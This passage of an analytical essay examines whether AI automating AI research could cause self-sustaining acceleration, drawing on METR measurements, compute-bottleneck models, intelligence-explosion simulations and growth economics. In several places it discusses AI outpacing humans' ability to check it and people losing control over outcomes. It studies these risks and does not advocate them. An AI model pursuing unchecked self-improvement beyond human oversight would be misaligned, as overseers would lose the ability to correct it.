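That is strong evidence that those agents could not take over research, but METR claims less than that about Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw "signs of life". If people choose the questions and AI writes the code, the team will still work faster. Salvaggio's objection is stronger against the extrapolation, because people who must choose and redirect every experiment will eventually limit the pace. Salvaggio also expects many copies of one model to converge on the same ideas, in which case adding copies would help less than the simple growth models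 imply.

Code that passes a test may also be worth less than it seems. METR's *Notes* includes a March 2026 study of AI agents' code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of them.

### What researchers expected

Researchers were divided before any of these measurements appeared. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes discoveries. One expected a tool that would make their coding five times as fast.

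The participants agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who may know more because they can see unreleased models, but who also work at firms that are betting on rapid progress. The sample was not representative. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part, and ten of those 25 came through recommendations or professional contacts.

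METR's result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees had predicted that companies would increasingly keep their strongest research models to themselves. If they are right, outsiders who track only public models will notice an acceleration late.

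### A faster pace or a rising one

A one-time gain in research speed does not last. Suppose AI suddenly triples research effort and then gets no more helpful. Overall progress doubles at first, by the same arithmetic as in Cotra's first step. But researchers also use up the easier ideas three times as fast, so progress slows. With the rough figures used to test her estimate, the pace falls to about 1.3 times the old rate after six months and 1.1 times after a year. To keep the pace doubled, AI's help has to keep growing, and to raise it further, that help has to grow even faster.

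Even if progress is speeding up, it may not be self-sustaining. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, though no faster than before. If its models became more helpful because they were trained with more compute, progress would slow once compute stopped growing, but it might not slow if the gains came from better algorithms found by AI. METR's published figures don't show which of these caused the gains.

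In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) therefore expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he previously expected, but he has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI does more research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. He thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour.

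Davidson changed his mind less about the other two steps. AI labour seems to have doubled the pace of progress even though compute didn't grow any faster, so he rejects some economists' view that a shortage of compute would cancel nearly all of the benefit. (This assumes that AI labour caused the doubling, and the evidence for that is mostly redacted.) Compute could still become the bottleneck later, especially if some algorithms can only be discovered in larger training runs. On the third step, he thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than from extra effort. He concludes that it "still could go either way". Even without self-sustaining acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, which he thinks is already more than we can handle.

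The simplest way to distinguish these possibilities would be to repeat METR's comparison every six months, including unreleased models and dating them from when staff first used them. If the speed-up fell from 1.9 back to 1.3, that would suggest a one-time gain. If it stayed near 1.9, AI's help would have to be growing steadily. If it rose to 3 or 4 while compute grew no faster, the feedback would be getting stronger.

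A company could also measure the first of Davidson's steps by randomly giving some of its researchers the newest model and others the previous one. This would avoid the main problem with METR's second trial, which was that participants had to work without AI. The company could test whether compute is the bottleneck by holding some teams' experiment budgets fixed and seeing whether better models still helped them make progress.

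Outsiders could count discoveries to help judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of acceleration. In April, METR had sorted the contributions of people and AI agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone can study these records without a company's permission, but a run of mathematical proofs doesn't necessarily mean that AI development has sped up.

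The benchmark comparison may be the first of these to stop working. Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on more and more of the tests behind AECI, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If companies can't make harder tests quickly enough, the scores could flatten even as progress speeds up.

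## What could stop exponential improvement?

AI progress could be exponential for years without being self-sustaining, because the growth may come from people's work rather than from the AI itself. The best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Cunningham and colleagues cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors took more and more research.

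In 80,000 Hours' figures, the millionfold gain in chip performance from 1971 to 2011 took an 18-fold increase in investment. Using these figures in Jones's equation, and assuming that researchers never duplicate one another's work, we estimate that chips would have improved only about 660-fold by 2011 if investment had stayed at its 1971 level. That is between nine and ten doublings instead of twenty, each slower than the last. A chart of chip performance alone would not show that the growth depended on rising investment.

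The same figures give chips an r of nearly 5 (twenty doublings of output for about four of input). If chips could have done the chip designers' work, progress would have sped up. So the history of Moore's law doesn't count against feedback from AI, but it shows that a smooth exponential is not evidence of such feedback. Whether a smooth exponential can continue depends on which inputs have been growing and what happens when they stop growing.

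### If computing power grew more slowly

For AI, the obvious input is computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much compute OpenAI used for training and experiments from 2018 to 2025. It grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate as the time horizons of OpenAI's models. Their explanation has two parts:

time horizon = F(A × C)

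dA/dt ∝ E^λ A^(1−β)

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is compute for experiments. The second line is Jones's equation with experiment compute in place of researchers. In the long run, efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, and the time horizon is a power of effective compute, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's. Better algorithms can't make up the difference, because algorithmic progress depends on experiments and slows down too.

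Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Algorithms hardly vary within each family. Time horizon rose as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. The fit improved when they accounted for the larger Llama models being trained on too little data for their size. They consider the results consistent with their theory but not decisive.

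One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. If the earlier trend continued, a model would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that level in 2033, and it would reach an 80 per cent success rate on those tasks seven years later than the trend implies.

If growth slows, harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen at the slower rate. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months for three doublings and every 14 months after that. Compared with a constant 7-month doubling time, a milestone four doublings away arrives 7 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 35 months late.

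These dates are already outdated. Even at METR's long-run doubling time, the time horizon would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to a working month of about 167 hours in about two years.

A more serious problem is that the model does not account for AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues say that it rules out self-sustaining acceleration from software, because research labour never limits progress in the model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of the time horizon somewhat, and that more work on algorithms would partly offset this. It also predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would allow AI to complete month-long tasks sooner.

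METR later found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, which fits the compute-only model poorly. The model could explain the speedup only if compute for experiments grew faster, which the published evidence doesn't rule out.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Suppose AI gives a laboratory 100 times as much research labour but no more chips. Progress speeds up a great deal if extra thought can replace experiments, for instance by choosing better ones or learning more from small ones. Economists would then call labour and compute substitutes. But if every idea eventually needs a large test run, the two are complements, and researchers will have to wait for the same chips.

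The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a pair of inputs falls between these cases. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. In the table, compute is fixed and has the same weight as labour.

| Research labour | Research output, σ = 2 | Research output, σ = 1 | Research output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
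| 100 times as much | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| A million times as much | 250,000 times | 1,000 times | 2.00 times |

The middle column corresponds to Cotra's calculation for Anthropic, in which labour and compute matter equally. In the last column, no amount of labour can more than double output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the condition for explosive growth in each case. If σ is above 1, λ must still exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, growth would explode if labour had all the weight but not if it had half. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers working at a constant rate could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

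They estimated σ from how companies divide their spending between compute and researchers. The price of compute has fallen far relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by shifting heavily towards compute, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, one per company per year.

Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, well within the range that would allow an explosion. But leading models have grown, so an experiment near their size now takes more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-size experiments instead, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

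I would not lean on either number, and neither do they.

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This fixes in advance the number of full-size experiments, which the second estimate depends on. The ratio is also in doubt. It comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments at OpenAI that year took nine times as much compute as final training runs.

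AI researchers tend to think that compute matters less than the second estimate implies. Those interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow them by 40 per cent. With equal weights and σ at 1, the slowdown would be 68 per cent. But nobody has experienced a several-hundredfold increase in labour, which is a much larger change than a tenfold cut in compute.

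The Anthropic evidence doesn't settle the question either. Davidson concluded from it that a shortage of compute would not cancel most of the benefit of AI labour, but a twofold or threefold gain is compatible with a ceiling only slightly higher, because returns would stay good until shortly before that ceiling. Tadepalli's model omits this bottleneck, so his result that acceleration sustains itself in 49 per cent of draws assumes that the need for experiments doesn't slow progress.

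AI could raise the ceiling by learning more from small experiments. If researchers can reliably predict full-size results from tests a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat this multiplier as constant, but a better researcher might increase it. More efficient algorithms don't help in the same way, because the leading model grows along with the experiments.

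### Algorithms that need scale

Some algorithms are useful only in large training runs, so recent gains in efficiency may have depended on growing compute. Several groups have studied this, including Gundlach and colleagues (2025). *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a network on each piece of text, is 1.1 times as efficient as the standard design in a small run but 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger.

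If a company discovers a method whose gain grows with compute and then greatly increases its compute, the measured gain will be close to 4. During a software explosion, compute would hardly grow, so the gain would stay near 1.1. Estimates of r that use the larger gain are therefore too high.

Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare each new model with a recent one. In another invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the compute of its 2025 model. The old algorithms would have needed about 3.3 times as much compute to match the 2026 model, but only 2.5 times as much at the 2025 scale. More frequent comparisons would shrink this gap further, since compute grows less between them.

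Even a small error matters when r is close to 1. Because r depends on growth rates, the relevant comparison is between the logarithms of 2.5 and 3.3, and the first is about a quarter smaller. That correction would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Davidson's numbers are made up, so this isn't evidence about the real r, but it suggests that the "small" error is too large to ignore.

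Fixed compute could also slow progress in a way that better measurement wouldn't fix, because each increase in scale has given researchers new easy improvements to find. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) accounts for this by using an estimate of progress in image recognition at a fixed level of performance. Efficiency doubled every 16 months on that measure, compared with every 9 months on the paper's initial measure. This adjustment alone lowers the paper's estimate of r from about 3 to 1.7.

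### Chips, power, money and data

More compute would ease all of these problems, but companies can't add it at will. Chip plants take years to build. A data centre needs a site, a grid connection and permission to operate, so local opposition can delay a project even when its chips are ready and paid for. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute, and think politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially even if AI meets the technical conditions for acceleration.

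AI companies cannot indefinitely increase their spending on computing faster than the economy grows. Suppose they spend 1 per cent of world output on computing and triple that every year, while the economy grows by 3 per cent. Their spending would equal world output in a little over four years. Long before then, growth in their spending would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy. If a dollar buys 40 per cent more computing each year, growth in total compute would fall from 4.2-fold a year to 1.4-fold. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a seven-month doubling time for the horizon would then lengthen to more than two years.

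AI could keep spending growing for longer by speeding up the economy or making chips cheaper, but both feedback loops are slow, so spending might flatten before they have much effect.

These supply limits threaten the present trend more than they threaten a software explosion. Today's progress depends on compute growing several-fold a year, and would slow if that growth stopped. Models of a software explosion usually assume that compute has already stopped growing, so a shortage of power stations doesn't contradict them. A shortage would make an explosion less likely if it came early enough to keep companies from building AI that can do the research, or if extra labour turned out to be a poor substitute for experiments.

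Data may limit AI progress less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues cite several authors who expect a shortage of good data to hold capabilities back, and others who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each example. Human learning is some evidence for the second view. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a brain with about 100 trillion connections processes only about a billion data points in thirty years, so a system can become an expert with very little data for its size. They also warn that companies may have to spend significant compute generating good data, which they did not need to do in the past. In that case, a shortage of data would lead to a shortage of compute.

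### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Even without a hard limit, a loop can also be too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the AI self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to keep itself going. He expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, but no sudden jump to superintelligence soon.

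*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the argument that AI can so far automate only short pieces of research and that each further gain in capability speeds up research by less, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. The scaling law for language models, a power law with a small exponent, follows this pattern. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

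How steeply returns diminish depends on how capability is measured. Ten times the compute reduces loss slightly and adds a modest number of ECI points. On METR's chart, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew about as fast as the company's compute, so returns hardly diminished. Naam's list of replies to his later article on time horizons includes the complaint that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. These measures can't settle whether diminishing returns would stop exponential improvement, because they don't show how much a better model helps with research.

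Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration avoids the problem. It multiplies the ECI points gained from better algorithms by the research help gained from each point, so the units cancel out. Naam uses their model, but Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures put the research help at 9 per cent per ECI point, against a threshold of 15 per cent, so the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger to meet the condition.

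If the whole difference came from how much AI helps researchers, Naam's range would imply a gain of only 1.5 to 3 per cent per point. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that would make research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which is probably too high. But METR's later estimate that AI caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress is hard to reconcile with the bottom of Naam's range. His claim that there was no sign of acceleration also looks wrong now, since Epoch AI had already found a speed-up on three of its four metrics in April.

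The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes for the opposing view, compares AI research with mathematics. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects similar progress in AI research, where computers can also check many of the answers. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that progress will stay slow because it started slowly. It is weaker on bottlenecks, because testing a new training method may take thousands of chips for a month, whereas a mathematician can test an argument by thinking about it.

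### How far could software go?

Davidson and Houlden try to combine several of these limits in one simulation. It begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. Four quantities determine the outcome, and the simulation draws each at random from a range.

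| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Share of a doubling in speed from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Their middle value for r already includes several of the limits above. They start from Epoch AI's 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to about 4 to include the gains that Eth and Davidson thought it missed. Then they lower it to 3 because experiment compute is fixed, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware is fixed, and to 1.2 because earlier AI will have used up some of the easier improvements. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit.

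Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that limit is by comparing AI with people. They guess that training an AI able to do all AI research would take about 10^28 calculations, whereas a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement, with a range from a hundredfold to a millionfold.

Davidson and Houlden then list ways to learn more efficiently than people do. A brain may have far too little data for its size, which could account for a factor of 10 to 100,000. Experts spend most of their lives on things other than their speciality (3 to 10), and much of what they study is badly explained (3 to 300). Brains are also made of slow cells and have to fit inside a skull (3 to 100). Together with a few smaller items, these factors multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10^10 because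 some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and people gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress.

Nobody has observed gains on that scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, a little under three orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden say it is massively uncertain how far away the limits are.

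Their results compare progress after full automation with the recent pace of AI progress from software and compute together.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The 60 per cent estimate follows fairly directly from the assumptions. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so with compute fixed, matching three years of overall progress would take six years of software progress at its previous pace. If r stayed at 1, software would have to improve six times as fast to do this in one year. Their middle estimate of the initial speed-up is 8, and r starts slightly above 1, so the odds are slightly better than even.

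Fitting ten years of progress into one requires more favourable conditions. The initial speed-up isn't enough on its own unless it is at least twentyfold, so r usually has to be well above 1, and the limit has to be more than ten years of progress away. Each of these two conditions has a roughly even chance of holding, and progress slows well before it reaches the limit. Adding time to retrain models barely changes the results. Starting the simulation earlier, with AI that gradually takes over research, raises the chance of ten years of progress in one from about 20 to about 30 per cent.

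The simulation also assumes that σ is 1. If labour and experiments are complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, even the initial eightfold speed-up may be out of reach. Returns might also collapse long before the final limit, perhaps because many improvements need huge experiments. Davidson and Houlden mention that possibility and cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025), who doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. But the simulation is conservative in holding compute constant, since compute would probably still be growing. The percentages are best read as a summary of Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, and the two say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

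### A limit can be a long way off

Every process described here has a limit, but the limits differ enormously. Code that already runs a chip at half its maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. If ten separate parts of AI development could each double the efficiency of the whole, together they would improve it by a factor of about a thousand, which is three years of progress at the recent pace.

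Six years of progress would multiply effective compute by a million. Using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden describe how this might take a company from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million that think 120 times as fast. Each would also surpass the best human expert by more than that expert surpasses an ordinary one. The company would still have these researchers even if progress then stopped for good.

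A distant ceiling also gives people little extra time before AI becomes too advanced to check. Suppose again that AI is a useful colleague at a capability of 4 and too advanced for humans to check at 8. Exponential growth at a rate of 0.2 takes about 3.5 units of time to get from 4 to 8. A ceiling at 100 lengthens that to 3.7, and a ceiling at 10 lengthens it to 9. Only a ceiling below 8 would keep AI at a level that people can check.

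## Does faster AI progress bring equally fast change in the economy?

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) sees reason to expect that AI will change the economy more slowly than AI itself improves. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times as productive. American income per person has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Still, in slides for a talk on the same subject, Jones predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

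### Weak links

A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Economists call such slow steps weak links because they limit output no matter how fast the other steps become.

Suppose a joiner takes one day to design a kitchen and one day to fit it. If software makes the design instant, she finishes a kitchen every day instead of every two days, so her output only doubles. The same arithmetic limits the gain from making an AI's practice cheaper while the cost of pretraining stays fixed.

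Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. In their model, growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. But The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains that automating most tasks has very different effects from automating all of them, and that research has its own weak links.

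Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for how much total output rises if some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes:

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When both are one half, the gain is exactly 2, as in the joiner's case.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
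|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 per cent of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of GDP | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 per cent of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, at which infinitely productive cognitive work raises output by just under a fifth. The size of the gain depends heavily on σ. At 0.75 the same automation more than triples output, and at 1 a single infinitely productive task would make output infinite. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily capital substitutes for labour, which is a related but different measure.

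The formula also leaves everyone else's work unchanged. If all the displaced office workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the one-time gain in output would be about 48 per cent instead of 19.

Weak links can also protect jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans. When AI does one part of a job well, the other parts can become more valuable.

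### When would growth explode?

Most past growth came from giving machines new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at their actual rate. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research when each task was automated, a measurement they describe as "heroic". If they are right, an AI adds much less to GDP by going from very good to superb at coding than by learning a new job.

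One growth model contains a feedback loop, in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. If machines improve as fast as they have in American business generally, the model projects that growth will reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and that incomes in 2060 will be 13 per cent higher than they would be without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

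In the slower version, growth eventually explodes if machines take over every task and falls to a low rate if people always keep some. But it would take 75 years before anyone could tell from the path of income which case applies. As with early data on AI capability, many years of GDP figures may not be enough to tell which growth law applies.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an explosion that comes much sooner. In its model, discoveries in several research sectors speed up research in the others, and rising economic output funds more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

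Two feedback loops that would each fade out alone can together sustain explosive growth. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in technology leads to a further 0.6 per cent through research and a further 0.5 per cent through the money that extra output provides. The research loop alone would bring the total improvement to 2.5 per cent before dying out, and the money loop alone would bring it to 2 per cent. With both loops, each 1 per cent improvement leads to a further 1.1 per cent, so each round is bigger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues include a similar loop because the money can also buy compute and data, which may relieve shortages that would otherwise stall research.

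In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI automates all software research and just 5 per cent of research in other sectors. This result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

That condition explains most of the gap between six years and several decades. Jones and Tonetti assume that automation will proceed roughly as it has before, at least in the fastest industry, whereas Davidson and colleagues start with AI already doing all software research. The blogger Bayesian Investor disputes Jones and Tonetti's assumption in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The fastest scenario in one version of their model has growth of 13 per cent by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30 per cent because automation will come earlier than they allow. Past automation is a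 reasonable guide to how hard the remaining tasks are, but not to how quickly they will be automated if machines can do the research.

Trammell and Korinek review the economics of full automation and find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all of production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it on its own.

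Most forecasters expect change much closer to Jones's slow version. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow 2.5 per cent a year. When asked to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts forecast about 4 per cent. At that rate the economy doubles in about 18 years, whereas even Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires it to double in four.

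The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise attributes much of the dispute to weak links, which economists consider a much more serious constraint than AI researchers do. Better measurements of AI capability are therefore unlikely to settle the dispute on their own.

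### The pace of human organisations

People may keep doing a task long after a machine can do it, because they haven't changed how they work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to other major technologies, such as electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a further step, diffusion, in which organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think each step has its own speed limit, and expect the economic transformation to take decades.

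Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They think this would remain true even if AI improved itself, since many of the limits on its power are outside the system. For example, an AI can't shorten a licensing procedure by rewriting its own code.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. But they still expect human and organisational change to determine the speed of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could do some of the testing and whether regulators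 could change their procedures, whereas some people ignore the trials and others treat their length as fixed. If such changes are possible, the speed of economic change is partly a political choice, which the equations for AI capability do not include.

### Why adoption might be faster this time

AI might do much of the work of its own adoption. A firm that buys ordinary software has to connect it to old systems, rewrite its procedures and train its staff. A capable enough AI could write the connecting code, read the manuals and use the same screens and email as an employee, so the firm would have less to reorganise.

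However, AI progress can't make people accept the technology. Kapoor and colleagues point to resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and to bans on legal advice from AI. In both cases the technology can do more than it is allowed to do, and improving it doesn't necessarily help.

New firms could also avoid the slow reorganisation that old ones need. Suppose companies run mostly by AI start with 0.1 per cent of an industry and double their share every six months. They would have half of it after about four and a half years, even if no established firm changed. That seems possible for companies that sell software or write advertisements. It seems much less likely for hospitals or railways, where a new firm needs licences, buildings and public trust before it can grow. The argument is therefore stronger for some industries than others, and the slow industries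 are also the most likely weak links.

### More activity than output

Early evidence from programming fits the weak-links argument. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise to match.

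By the joiner's arithmetic, making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 per cent if coding made up 36 per cent of the work behind a release and everything else took as long as before. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56 per cent. The calculation is rough, because the 180 per cent is the top of a range and extra activity isn't the same as extra speed. Some of the new code may also belong to unreleased projects.

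Scientists report a similar problem. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing. This fits a model by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in which AI's effect on a research field depends on how many of the tasks it does, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress.

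Both studies describe AI that helps people with part of their work, so they can't show what would happen if AI also did the reviewing, testing and selling. Ordinary GDP growth so far is also weak evidence against a later acceleration, because previous technological revolutions took years or decades to appear in economic data, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*.

### Is GDP the right measure?

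An AI takeoff could be dangerous before it shows up in GDP. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the most important moment is when people lose the ability to change how things turn out, and that this could happen before economic growth speeds up. For example, a company might use its most powerful systems itself instead of selling them.

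Jones and Tonetti's formula supports him, though they built it to explain slow growth. They estimate that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent or less. An AI that could write any program could probably also break into many computers, but GDP would barely reflect this, partly because it values things at their prices. Computers are everywhere, but they have become so cheap that information technology is still only a few per cent of the American economy.

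GDP can also understate AI's benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts Jones's case for slow growth but suggests that better health could matter more to people than the extra output.

GDP growth is still useful for judging whether people are getting richer and whether the economy can keep paying for more compute. It may also track military strength reasonably well, as long as strength depends on factories. Christiano's definition of takeoff by economic doublings therefore makes sense for measuring impact, but a government that waited for the economy to double in four years before preparing for dangerous AI could be far too late.

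### Which outcomes need wide adoption?

Higher incomes depend on change across the economy, because no single company's data centre can make a whole economy grow by 10 per cent a year. Mass unemployment does too, because it requires thousands of employers to replace their staff. A new cure for a disease needs trials, manufacturing and doctors who prescribe it. The loop in which AI earnings fund further AI development also eventually needs paying customers.

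A software intelligence explosion needs only one company with enough chips, and a cyberattack needs only one attacker. Jones points out that weak links may bring such risks sooner even while they delay the benefits. Large economic gains arrive only when nearly all the links are strong, but someone can do great damage by breaking one. His examples are using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

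This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that we needn't worry as much about the speed of development. They are right that AI has to be in use to cause harm, but it may be enough for one criminal to use it, or for its developer to use it for research. Neither has to wait for firms to reorganise or for laws to change.

Faster progress also leaves ordinary use further behind the best systems. Suppose the economy takes five units of time to adopt each new level of AI, and capability goes from 4 to 8 as in the earlier examples. In the linear world that rise takes 20 units, so most firms have been using level-4 AI for 15 units when level 8 arrives. In the exponential world it takes about 3.5 units, and in the p = 2 world about 0.6, so level 8 arrives before most firms have adopted level 4. In these two faster worlds, dangers from level-8 AI that need only a few users would come before most of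 the economic benefits of level-4 AI, whereas in the linear world those benefits would come first.

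## Does faster progress leave too little time to correct mistakes?

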